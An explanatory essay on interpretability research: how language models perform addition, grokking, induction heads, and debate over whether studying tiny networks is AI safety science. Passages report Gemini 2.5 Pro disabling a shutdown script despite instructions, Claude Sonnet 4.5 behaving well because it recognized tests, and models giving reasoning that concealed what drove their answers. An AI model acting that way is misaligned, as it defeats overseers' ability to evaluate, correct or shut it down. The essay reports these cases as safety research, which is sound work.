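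Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these waves by removing the slow or the fast ones from different parts of the network. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors fit the explanation. Without the slow waves in its MLPs, the model still got the last digit right but tended to be wrong by 10, 50 or 100. Without the fast waves in its attention layers, it was wrong by less than 6.

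The waves came from the original training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network from random weights on addition alone, it developed no waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached 54% from random weights. With the pretrained model's number embeddings, kept fixed during training, it reached 100% in all five runs. In modular addition, by contrast, a network learns waves from training on the task alone.

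### A helix or a collection of rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock algorithm in three models without training them further: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters each. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a model's internal vector for a number a as

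helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a matrix fitted to the model. The list has nine entries, a itself and two for each period. With a single period, the formula traces a helix, because the point goes round a circle while it moves steadily along a line.

They tested the helix formula by patching, which means replacing part of a network's internal state during a run. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then swapped in the vector for the right one. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34. The formula's version of the vector raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09.

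In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers convert it into logits. This sequence resembles the Clock algorithm, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they only hypothesize that the model uses the angle-sum identities. The Pizza algorithm also produces waves in a + b, so finding these waves does not show which method the model uses. The a + b helix mattered least in Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models they studied.

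In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that language models have no single algorithm for arithmetic. They attribute correct answers to a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, each stored in individual neurons. For example, one neuron in Llama-3-8B responds to subtraction problems whose result is between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68. Other rules depend on whether a number is even or what range it falls in.

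About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for the model to do arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems where that rule applied, and by less on other problems. Several rules support each answer, so losing one does not always change it. On average, more neurons had rules that applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together these neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer.

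Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate with a stored fact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of the model from units called features, many of which stand for a recognizable concept, and traced how the features influence one another. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. A parallel pathway uses the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

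The model also uses the stored fact outside explicit sums. One passage cited volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of publication was 1959 + 36, or 1995. The feature for 6 + 9 was active just before the model predicted the year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

### How far the accounts conflict

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts this research into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp. Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neuron, and both camps can be right. Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 as a rule, but it is also part of a wave with a period of 10. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 serves the same function as a wave with a long period.

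They disagree about whether the neurons are organized into an algorithm, whose parts must fit together, or implement a bag of independent rules. Later evidence favours some organization. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports causal evidence, from a wide range of models, that separate groups of neurons produce the different digits of an answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) adds that "the addition circuit" is a misleading name, because several computations run in parallel and each one alone leaves the answer ambiguous.

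Findings also differ on what attention layers and MLPs contribute. Zhou and colleagues found that attention layers supply most of the high-frequency waves. In the other models, attention mostly copies the inputs to the last token, and the MLPs compute the sum. Zhou and colleagues' main model had received extra training on addition, which may explain the difference.

Waves can also be misleading evidence of what a model's number embeddings encode. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined. The same periods appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had the stronger wave with a period of 10, but a simple classifier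 trained to read a number's last digit from its embedding scored about 0 for the LSTM and 85 for the transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

Fu and colleagues list Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred modular structure from such waves. The criticism applies less to Nanda and colleagues' work, which also used ablations to show that the network's answers depended on the waves. But the criticism does mean that waves in a language model's embeddings are weak evidence that the model uses them to add.

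### Six months after August

Calendar questions are a more direct test because they require modular addition. Language models represent the months as points on a circle. A model using the Clock algorithm would find the month six months after August by rotating halfway round that circle.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model uses a different method. To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 by ordinary addition and then converts 14 into February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays and hours.

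Researchers moved part of the model's internal state from a question about months into an addition problem. The model then gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers after the transfer, so the model had not yet converted the sum to a month. When the model answered a month question wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the transfer still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, so it could fail at the conversion alone.

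The addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. When they were kept and the rest of that MLP was switched off, accuracy was 86%. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the outputs of each group add up to a point on a circle that represents the sum. None of the groups has a period of 7, 12 or 24, and the model could not do explicit modular arithmetic with any of those numbers as the modulus.

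Llama's MLP neurons multiply two weighted sums of their inputs, which the ReLU neurons in the modular addition network cannot do directly. On calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one weighted sum from the starting month, day or hour and the other from the number to add. This brings the model closer to the Clock algorithm, whose angle-sum identities need products of this kind. In plain addition, however, both weighted sums responded to both numbers. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they do not explain how it converts 14 into February.

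The waves in language models are thus similar to those in the small networks, but their periods have a different origin. The frequencies in the modular addition networks varied with the random seed, whereas language models repeatedly use periods that suit decimal numbers. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers on addition in base 15, the networks instead learned embeddings that revealed remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15.

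Adding long numbers involves difficulties that modular addition of single tokens does not. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, and found that all three got worse as the numbers got longer. Between 63% and 92% of their errors came from misaligning the digits of the two numbers or from mistakes in borderline carries, where two digits add up to 9 or 10. A model that gets each borderline carry wrong 1% of the time will correctly answer a sum with 50 of them only about 60% of the time. The Clock algorithm does not involve digits or carries, so it does not help predict these errors.

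There is good causal evidence that several language models use waves to do addition. It is plausible but unproven that they combine the waves as the Clock algorithm does. The calendar questions show that knowing how a small network solves a problem is not enough to predict how a language model will solve it.

### Grokking during pretraining

The main modular addition network grokked after thousands of passes over the same few examples. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, usually going through it about once. Small networks that received endless new data did not grok, so language models should not grok in the original sense during pretraining, except perhaps on material that recurs in the text.

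In the most recent study, *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for delays of this kind in grammar. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text, then tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. From each sentence they took a short phrase containing the grammatical contrast, and they counted a pair as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text.

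On five kinds of grammatical contrast, accuracy reached 80% on exposed pairs before it did on the others. To check whether this delay was due to chance in how the pairs were divided, Muckatira and colleagues compared it with the delays from 1,000 random divisions into groups of the same sizes. A sixth contrast met their selection criteria but showed no delay in any of three runs, and they left it out of the main analysis.

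The delay need not mean that the models first memorized phrases and then learned the rule. Muckatira and colleagues point out that a model may have been trained on many other phrases that follow the rule. The training text was also new at each step, so later improvement could come from additional examples. Phrases that appear word for word in the text probably use words that are more common, which a model might learn sooner, and the random divisions do not control for this. A pair also counted as exposed even if its phrase first appeared after the model had learned to judge the pair correctly.

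Fu and colleagues found no sudden transition when they followed number embeddings through the pretraining of a 300-million-parameter transformer. The waves, and the information a classifier could read from them, grew smoothly. They also trained transformers of the same size from random weights on sums up to 999, passing over about half a million pairs roughly 1,000 times. With the AdamW optimizer, one run grokked, but another with a different seed never generalized. One run is limited evidence, but it suggests that a much larger network can grok when it trains repeatedly on limited data.

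In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) make the strongest claim for grokking in a practical language model. They studied OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. Using ten versions saved during pretraining, they counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. They measured generalization on benchmarks for mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

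One study of a mixture-of-experts language model reports "local" grokking, in which performance on some benchmark questions rises well after the loss on related training texts has levelled off. During this delay, the routes that different texts took through the experts became more alike. The study found no single moment at which the whole model grokked. The changes in routing resemble the hidden progress in modular addition, because the internal computation kept changing while the training loss did not.

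The evidence for a sudden rise is weaker than it looks in the graphs. Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them reliably, so accuracy within each group is bound to rise at about that point. They also acknowledge that a model can have a low loss on a text before reading it, because of what it has learned from other texts. Earlier researchers might have called that generalization, so "memorized" means something different here than it does for modular addition. Muckatira and colleagues object that Li and colleagues gave each saved version some extra training before testing it, so the improvement may not be due to pretraining alone. They also object that the study defined grokking through training loss, without a validation set.

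The evidence on multi-step reasoning also comes from small networks. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which transformers trained from scratch on artificial reasoning problems learned to reason internally only after a long period of overfitting. The result extends grokking to another kind of task under similar conditions, but it does not show that large models learn to reason this way during pretraining.

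Together, these studies suggest that different abilities in a language model can generalize at different times and that training loss alone may not reveal when. They do not show that a large model that has memorized its training text will generalize with more training.

### Induction heads and sudden gains

In language models, the best-known sudden improvement that researchers have traced to a circuit involves induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, as the circuit for repeated strings did in Nanda and colleagues' small networks.

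*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes how Olsson and colleagues (2022) tracked induction heads through training. The heads formed in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the training loss showed a small bump. The survey notes that removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on it. To show that the head's formation caused the improvement, researchers have to interfere with that formation.

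*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a model simple enough to describe with 19 quantities. Three of them grew large during training and together made up an induction head. With only these three allowed to change, the head formed slightly sooner and training otherwise went much as before. In this model, at least, the induction head accounts for the fall in loss.

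Induction heads, however, form at about the same time as the ability they support, whereas in grokking the circuit forms long before the ability appears. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) examined this timing more closely by saving a 14-million-parameter model every 100 steps. Its induction heads began to form just before training on one repeated sequence started to affect how the model learned others. This short lead is some evidence that the circuit comes first, but it is much shorter than the hidden phase in grokking.

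*What Survives the Reset* (2026) compared models that began training with parts of an earlier "donor" model to a baseline without those parts. When the donor had been trained on English text, the new model formed induction heads before the baseline did. Its advantage in predicting text peaked at about 30% while the baseline still lacked these heads, and mostly disappeared as the baseline formed them, between 15 and 30 million words into training. A donor trained on artificial strings of brackets gave an early advantage of about 15% before either model had induction heads. An early gain can therefore have causes other than induction heads, even in a period when they usually form.

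The circuit that first produces an ability may also differ from the one in the finished model. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion parameters or more through training. All three could continue repeated text early on, but the heads responsible changed afterwards. In OLMoE, the two heads most specialized for induction when the ability appeared had scores of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training.

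This is a problem for tracing a finished network's circuit back through training, as Nanda and colleagues did with the key frequencies. A researcher who traced only OLMoE's final induction heads would miss the two heads that were most specialized at the start.

Some abilities develop without a sudden gain. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 training steps from step 23,000, when it could first do arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The neurons in the final collection of rules appeared gradually, and the rules were already the main source of correct answers at step 23,000. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an older method, whereas in grokking the addition circuit replaces memorization.

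A known circuit can explain an abrupt improvement in a language model, and tracking it can show when the improvement begins. Howe's forecasts for repeated text relied on this. But induction heads are an unusually simple circuit that researchers already know how to recognize. Other sudden gains may not have a long, detectable build-up, and researchers may not be able to find the relevant circuit before the ability appears.

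### How much of a language model researchers can explain

Even the modular addition network has neurons that nobody has explained, and ARC's unsolved network has only 432 weights. In language models, researchers have mostly tried to explain particular behaviours. The table shows how much they could explain.

| Source | What they studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Arithmetic in Llama-3-8B | A circuit reproduced 96% of the model's performance on problems it answers correctly |
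| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Sums of numbers up to 99 in GPT-J | 1% of the neurons were enough for 80% of the problems |
| Feucht and colleagues | Addition in Llama-3.1-8B | 28 neurons in one layer's MLP kept accuracy at 86%, compared with 95% for the full model |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Many kinds of prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku | The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried |

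These results are not directly comparable, and the first three mostly show which parts are sufficient for a task. Explaining what those parts do is harder. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to their selected neurons with formulas, performance was about 75% of what it was with the real values. All three results also concern arithmetic, where researchers know the right answer and can guess which patterns to look for.

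Lindsey and colleagues studied a wider range of behaviour, including poetry and medical questions, and were more cautious. They write that even in their successful cases, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their copy of the model is only approximate, and they take the attention patterns as given instead of explaining them. They therefore treat each trace as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

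Another approach is to train a model that is easier to explain. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every neuron connects to many others. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so each part has few connections. For a set of simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of each network as they could while preserving performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models that predicted text about equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the network could not easily take over.

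*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes weight-sparse models as retaining only some language ability. OpenAI compared sparse and dense models that predict text equally well, so the 16-fold figure does not include any extra size or computation a sparse model needs to match a dense one. More accurate circuits also have to be larger. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that including more connections can make a circuit as accurate as desired.

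OpenAI also tried to use sparse models to study existing dense ones, by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that convert the internal state of one model into that of the other. If this worked well enough, an explanation of the sparse model could help explain the dense one. But the explanation would still have to be tested on the dense model, which might carry out the same task differently.

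The 2026 study of individual parameters examined single weights instead of circuits in a sparse model trained on computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M as a dense comparison. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an explanation that passed the study's two checks, far more than in the dense models. This is encouraging for models built to be interpretable, but the study offers no comparable method for the dense models that people use. Even in a sparse model, explaining the weights one at a time may not be enough, because the same weight can contribute something different to each of many circuits.

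## Whether understanding tiny models is safety science

Much of the research on small networks that do arithmetic such as addition mod 113 comes from people who work on AI safety, even though these networks' mistakes harm nobody. Whether the research is itself safety science depends on whether the term refers to the researchers' aim, to what they study, or to what other people can do with the results.

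### Aim, subject matter and use

Research is safety science by aim if the researchers do it to make AI systems safer. It is safety science by subject matter if they study dangerous behaviour, such as deception, or systems capable of it. It is safety science by use if the results help someone find, prevent or limit such behaviour. The aim of research doesn't determine its use, since a team trying to prevent deception might learn nothing that helps, and a statistician with no interest in AI might invent a test that detects it.

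| | Aim | Subject matter | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | To understand generalization | Small networks that fill in tables | Gave later researchers a case of abrupt change to study |
| Nanda and colleagues | To understand and predict abrupt changes, partly because some are dangerous | Small networks that mostly do modular addition | A proof of concept, with measures specific to one task |
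| ARC | To predict AI systems' behaviour from their internals | Networks with 8 to 1,408 weights | No adequate estimate yet for the network with 432 weights |

None of this work has safety as its subject, but ARC's has the clearest safety aim. ARC wants to estimate the probability of behaviour too rare for ordinary testing to reveal. If a model did something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests would miss it 99.9% of the time, but a calculation from the weights might detect it. ARC says it focuses more on applications like this than on understanding for its own sake.

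*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, treats a concern for safety as one of the features that distinguish mechanistic interpretability from other research on neural networks. If so, almost any paper in the field counts as safety science when judged by its aim, however little it helps. Whether the work is useful for safety is a more informative test, and most of the dispute is about that.

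The experiments on modular addition required few resources. In *Interlude*, a blog post announcing the first results, Nanda describes them as independent research he did after leaving Anthropic. The network has one layer, and the code to replicate the paper is a notebook for Colab, a Google service that runs code from a browser, usually on a single GPU.

The method of analysis, however, came from research on language models. Nanda and colleagues write that they drew heavily on techniques Anthropic researchers had developed for transformers, and Nanda says the investigation would never have happened without mentoring from Anthropic's interpretability team. The experiments were inexpensive, but interpreting them relied on this earlier work and mentoring. Researchers also did not have to master tiny networks before they could learn anything from language models.

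The case for calling the work safety science by use needs four premises:

1. Knowing a network's algorithm helps people tell safe systems from unsafe ones.
2. The modular addition result shows that researchers can obtain such knowledge.
3. Some method, concept or fact learned from small networks applies to the systems that matter.
4. The work is worth its cost.

### Does knowing the algorithm help?

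Two systems can behave identically in every test for different reasons, and perhaps only one will keep behaving well afterwards. In 2025, Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend, and found none. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published in December 2025, explains that this was not good news because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

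Anthropic researchers corrected for this using a steering vector, which is the difference between the model's internal activity on a prompt about being tested and its activity on a contrasting prompt. They subtracted this vector while the model ran, which made the model less inclined to treat the situation as a test. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. Looking only at the model's answers had given too low a rate, and access to its internals allowed a better estimate.

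But the researchers succeeded without knowing the model's algorithm, using a single pair of prompts. Nanda, who now leads the DeepMind team, says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, that attempts at near-complete understanding were useless for this problem.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without studying its internals. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when it was told to allow the shutdown. The reasoning the model wrote out before acting suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

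A model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer. In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Nanda described a study in which models gave inconsistent answers when researchers reversed the order of the two things being compared. The models supported each answer with plausible reasoning that never mentioned the order. Steering vectors can also mislead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that the vector for recognizing tests might also include concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened, but someone who knew how the model computed its choice could check.

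This is the main argument of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* by Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, which appeared four days after the DeepMind team's post. Gao compares tests of behaviour to adding print statements to a faulty program. Each one gives a little information, but together they can mislead. Understanding the mechanism is more like using a debugger, which shows programmers wrong assumptions they didn't realize they were making. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

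Wiblin suggested to Nanda that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, deception could be in the 10% or the 1% they did not understand. Nanda agreed that interpretability cannot provide certainty and said people should not expect it from any single safety method. He still thinks detecting deception with moderate reliability would be very valuable when combined with other safeguards.

Knowing how a model works helps, but so far partial knowledge has helped most. This weakens the case for studying tiny networks in particular, because their advantage over larger ones is the chance of a nearly complete explanation.

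### Can researchers obtain such knowledge?

In a review posted under his original write-up with Lieberum, Nanda says that he was insecure about the work for a while but became proud of it. He thinks its main contribution was to prove that researchers can find an unexpected, non-trivial algorithm in a trained network. He also used the result in a talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, to persuade listeners who saw neural networks as a meaningless pile of linear algebra that mechanistic understanding is at least possible.

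Even Stephen Casper, a prominent critic who published the two challenge networks, wrote in 2023 that the analysis of modular addition was thorough enough to leave little plausible doubt about how the network worked. Later research has raised some doubts about how closely the network follows a pure Clock, but not about whether it adds with waves.

Casper objects to the choice of task. People use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to solve with an ordinary program, but everyone knows the rule for modular addition, which gives researchers an unrealistic advantage when they guess what a network might be doing. Casper also complains that such papers rarely explain their choice of task. If researchers try several tasks and publish only the one that gives a tidy result, readers will get too favourable an impression of the method. Nanda partly concedes the point, writing that he had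 "semi-accidentally" picked a problem on which interpretability was unusually easy.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Hiscott, gives a more general reason to doubt that such results will recur. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp may have to fit in a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if such a short explanation captured what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. They also quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

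The modular addition network fits this argument well. It has more than 200,000 weights, but one line of arithmetic describes its task, so a short explanation could cover most of what it does. What a language model does can't be described in one line, so any account of it would have to be much longer or leave out the unusual cases, which Hendrycks and Hiscott consider the most important for safety.

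One defence of the result is that knowing the rule for addition is different from knowing how a network applies it. Nanda did not expect to find waves, which do not appear in the rule a + b mod p. One example is also enough to refute the claim that trained networks are always unintelligible. It is much weaker evidence that a typical network is intelligible, and ARC's failure to explain a network with 432 weights is a reason for caution.

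### What could carry over to larger systems

The most specific finding from research on modular addition is the Clock algorithm. In his review, Nanda hoped it would be relevant to how language models add. Later research partly supported this. Several language models use periodic functions to add, but one of them answers calendar questions without doing modular addition.

The methods have carried over less well. Nanda describes his specific techniques as "not very useful on real models". Fourier transforms suit modular addition, but few other tasks have its structure. Ablation is much more widely useful, but language model researchers were already using it.

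The remaining argument for safety relevance rests on concepts, mainly the idea that an ability can build up inside a network before it affects performance. Here too, Nanda thinks people read too much into the result. He calls grokking a fragile, transitional state that occurs only when the training settings are just right, and he thinks treating it as a key to how language models learn is misleading. He also doubts that a model will suddenly grok "true reasoning", since reasoning probably depends on many circuits, each of which might appear at a different time.

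In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues discuss how progress measures might help with large models in three scenarios, which differ in how much of the model researchers manage to explain.

| What researchers can explain in large models | Where progress measures would come from | How likely Nanda and colleagues thought this was |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanisms behind much of their behaviour | The parts of those mechanisms, tracked during training | Unclear, since explanations that people can understand may not exist |
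| Only fragments, though they can explain small models fully | Small models, which would suggest what to track in large ones | Relatively plausible |
| No mechanisms that people can understand | Automated tools whose output nobody can follow, or measures that work on any task | They gave no estimate |

Small models matter most when researchers can explain only fragments of a large one, because finding a circuit in a small network helps them know what to look for in the large one. Nanda and colleagues give the example of induction heads, which researchers worked out in small models before tracking them in larger ones. Researchers would have little need for small models if they could explain most of a large model directly.

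If nobody could understand large models at all, small ones would instead serve as test beds, where researchers could try out a general warning signal on many networks whose mechanisms they already knew. The alarms researchers tested in 2026 are attempts at such a signal, but thresholds set on one task often failed on another. The evidence so far therefore favours the scenario in which researchers understand fragments, though it comes mostly from one unusually simple circuit. Nanda and colleagues said they were "cautiously optimistic" about applying their approach to language models.

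Casper doubts that success on small networks makes success on large ones much more likely. He thinks the hard part of explaining a network is coming up with a good hypothesis about its mechanism. Experts do this by hand on toy tasks, so the research doesn't address how to do it at scale. He argues that work on automating this step is the only kind of mechanistic interpretability the safety community should prioritize.

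One reader replied that in many areas of science, solving toy problems has led to theories that later helped with real ones. Casper accepted this but said that toy research should eventually lead to tools that compete with other engineering methods. He saw no clear trend towards this in the previous six years of research on circuits. AI agents have since taken over much of the manual labour, as they did in ARC's 2026 contest, so reliance on human experts is a smaller obstacle than in 2023. No one has yet shown whether agents can also supply the hypotheses.

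To make toy models more likely to help, Nanda recommends starting from something puzzling in larger networks, building the simplest network that shows it, explaining that network in detail, and then checking whether the lessons hold elsewhere. The last step is essential because they may not. The hidden progress found in modular addition also appears in other small tasks, but there is limited evidence for it in language models.

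### Is it worth the cost?

When the first write-up appeared in 2022, a reader with the username orthonormal called it "some of the most significant alignment work I've seen in recent years" and promised to explain why in a later post. Nanda thanked the reader, but said he would not count it among the significant alignment work himself and asked for the reasons.

In a later review, Nanda says he is proud of the research but thinks the case for doing more of it is weak. He describes work on algorithmic tasks as "largely played out" and doubts that there is much value in showing again that it can be done. He ultimately wants to understand artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He thinks even small language models are decent stand-ins for AGI, but that networks trained on algorithmic tasks are not, unless someone designs the task to capture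 an important property of real models. He also warns that people who enjoyed the modular addition result tend to underestimate how much harder it is to explain even a one-layer language model.

Apart from the proof of concept, Nanda's strongest claim for the work's usefulness is that it brought people into the field. The paper had over 100 citations in less than a year, although he says many of the citing papers use it only as evidence that the field exists. He puts more weight on papers that would not have existed without it, and lists four that build on it or take ideas from it, including those on the Pizza algorithm and circuit efficiency. One researcher he mentored said the paper drew them into the field.

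The network is also good for teaching because it trains quickly and students can compare their explanation with a known answer. Nanda and his co-author Jess Smith recorded themselves writing a replication of the paper and discussing each step. Someone who learns to form and test hypotheses this way can later apply the skill to language models.

Training researchers makes AI safer only if they go on to do useful work, and they might have done more good elsewhere. Nanda's review acknowledges that alignment research might benefit from shifting some effort from mechanistic interpretability to other approaches. By the July 2025 interview with Wiblin, the field had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in about five years, and Nanda thought it was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. But he also points out that people have different strengths, and that many enter interpretability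 for reasons other than safety and might not otherwise have worked on alignment.

The research could also do harm by helping developers build more capable AI. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a 2025 essay by Potts, presents such effects as a success for interpretability, crediting the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* treats the same kind of influence as a warning. It examines two papers on new architectures, which it judges will probably not speed up AI much, and also mentions the grokking papers by Power and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues. It still concludes that the possibility of such effects is a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research.

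A safety researcher raised the concern that understanding grokking better through work on modular addition could lead someone to a training method that makes networks generalize sooner. Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability research worried him least, because it was so specific to toy models and so far from the most advanced systems. He guessed that the benefits for alignment were minor to moderate and strongly outweighed the risk. The other researcher agreed that the work was beneficial overall.

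This defence also limits the work's value for safety, because the further modular addition is from advanced systems, the less it can help anyone build them or make them safe. Secrecy would have lost much of the benefit, which came from people reading the paper, copying the experiment and entering the field. The strongest reply to the worry is that the findings most likely to carry over to advanced systems, such as the idea of hidden progress, are more useful for monitoring training than for speeding it up. But some of the designs that remove the delay in grokking do speed up training on small tasks, so the two uses cannot be separated completely.

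### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

The question of how much more effort to put into tiny networks is part of a wider dispute about what interpretability is for. The DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aims for complete reverse-engineering. It now picks a goal that would help AGI go well, such as preventing models from acting differently when tested, and measures progress on a proxy task, a related problem that researchers can study in current models.

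The change followed disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which the team had worked on for much of 2024. These rewrite a network's internal activity as a list of features, only a few of them active at a time. The researchers made the features reproduce the original activity more accurately, but say this taught them little about whether the method was useful. They learned more from trying it on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods were usually better for detecting a concept researchers had already chosen.

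The same criticism applies to much of the evidence about modular addition. The share of variance that a formula explains measures how closely the formula matches a network, but not whether the match is useful. The DeepMind team leaves toy models off its list of settings where useful discoveries are likely, because researchers can too easily study quirks that don't generalize. The team says projects on toy models can be great, but it expects a more convincing explanation of how each one will help.

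Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend putting fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability in general. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. Their AI Frontiers article lists several methods that seemed promising and then disappointed. In one case from 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, did a single task, and the components they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study and control patterns of activity across many neurons. The steering vector that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is closer to this approach than to the analysis of modular addition.

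Gao responds to such pessimism with evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers needed over two dozen attention heads to explain how a language model performed one simple task, and they did not try to explain its MLPs. OpenAI's weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI trained new models to be easy to explain instead of explaining existing ones.

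Gao also thinks ambitious interpretability has good ways of measuring progress, such as causal scrubbing. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. He expects progress to go from small models to larger ones. Researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2 by first making a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

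A commenter on Gao's post doubted that anyone could fully understand an advanced model, since it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. The commenter argued that answering one question at a time would not avoid the problem, because hidden structure elsewhere in the model could make any answer wrong. The commenter still wanted ambitious research to continue alongside other approaches, partly because such research is more likely to apply to future systems very different from current ones.

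ARC makes the most direct case for studying tiny networks, arguing that ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormously complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. ARC thinks that explaining networks with a few hundred weights must probably become easy before anyone can fully understand a language model with billions. Language models can also do the tasks in ARC's collection, so a complete explanation of a language model would have to cover how it does them.

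The argument is persuasive for people who want full understanding, but it gives the DeepMind team little reason to change its approach, since the team no longer has that goal. The number of weights is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, since the modular addition network is larger but better understood. Parts of a language model might be easier to explain than some tiny networks. ARC's collection would still be useful if nobody ever explained it, because it would show how far away full understanding is.

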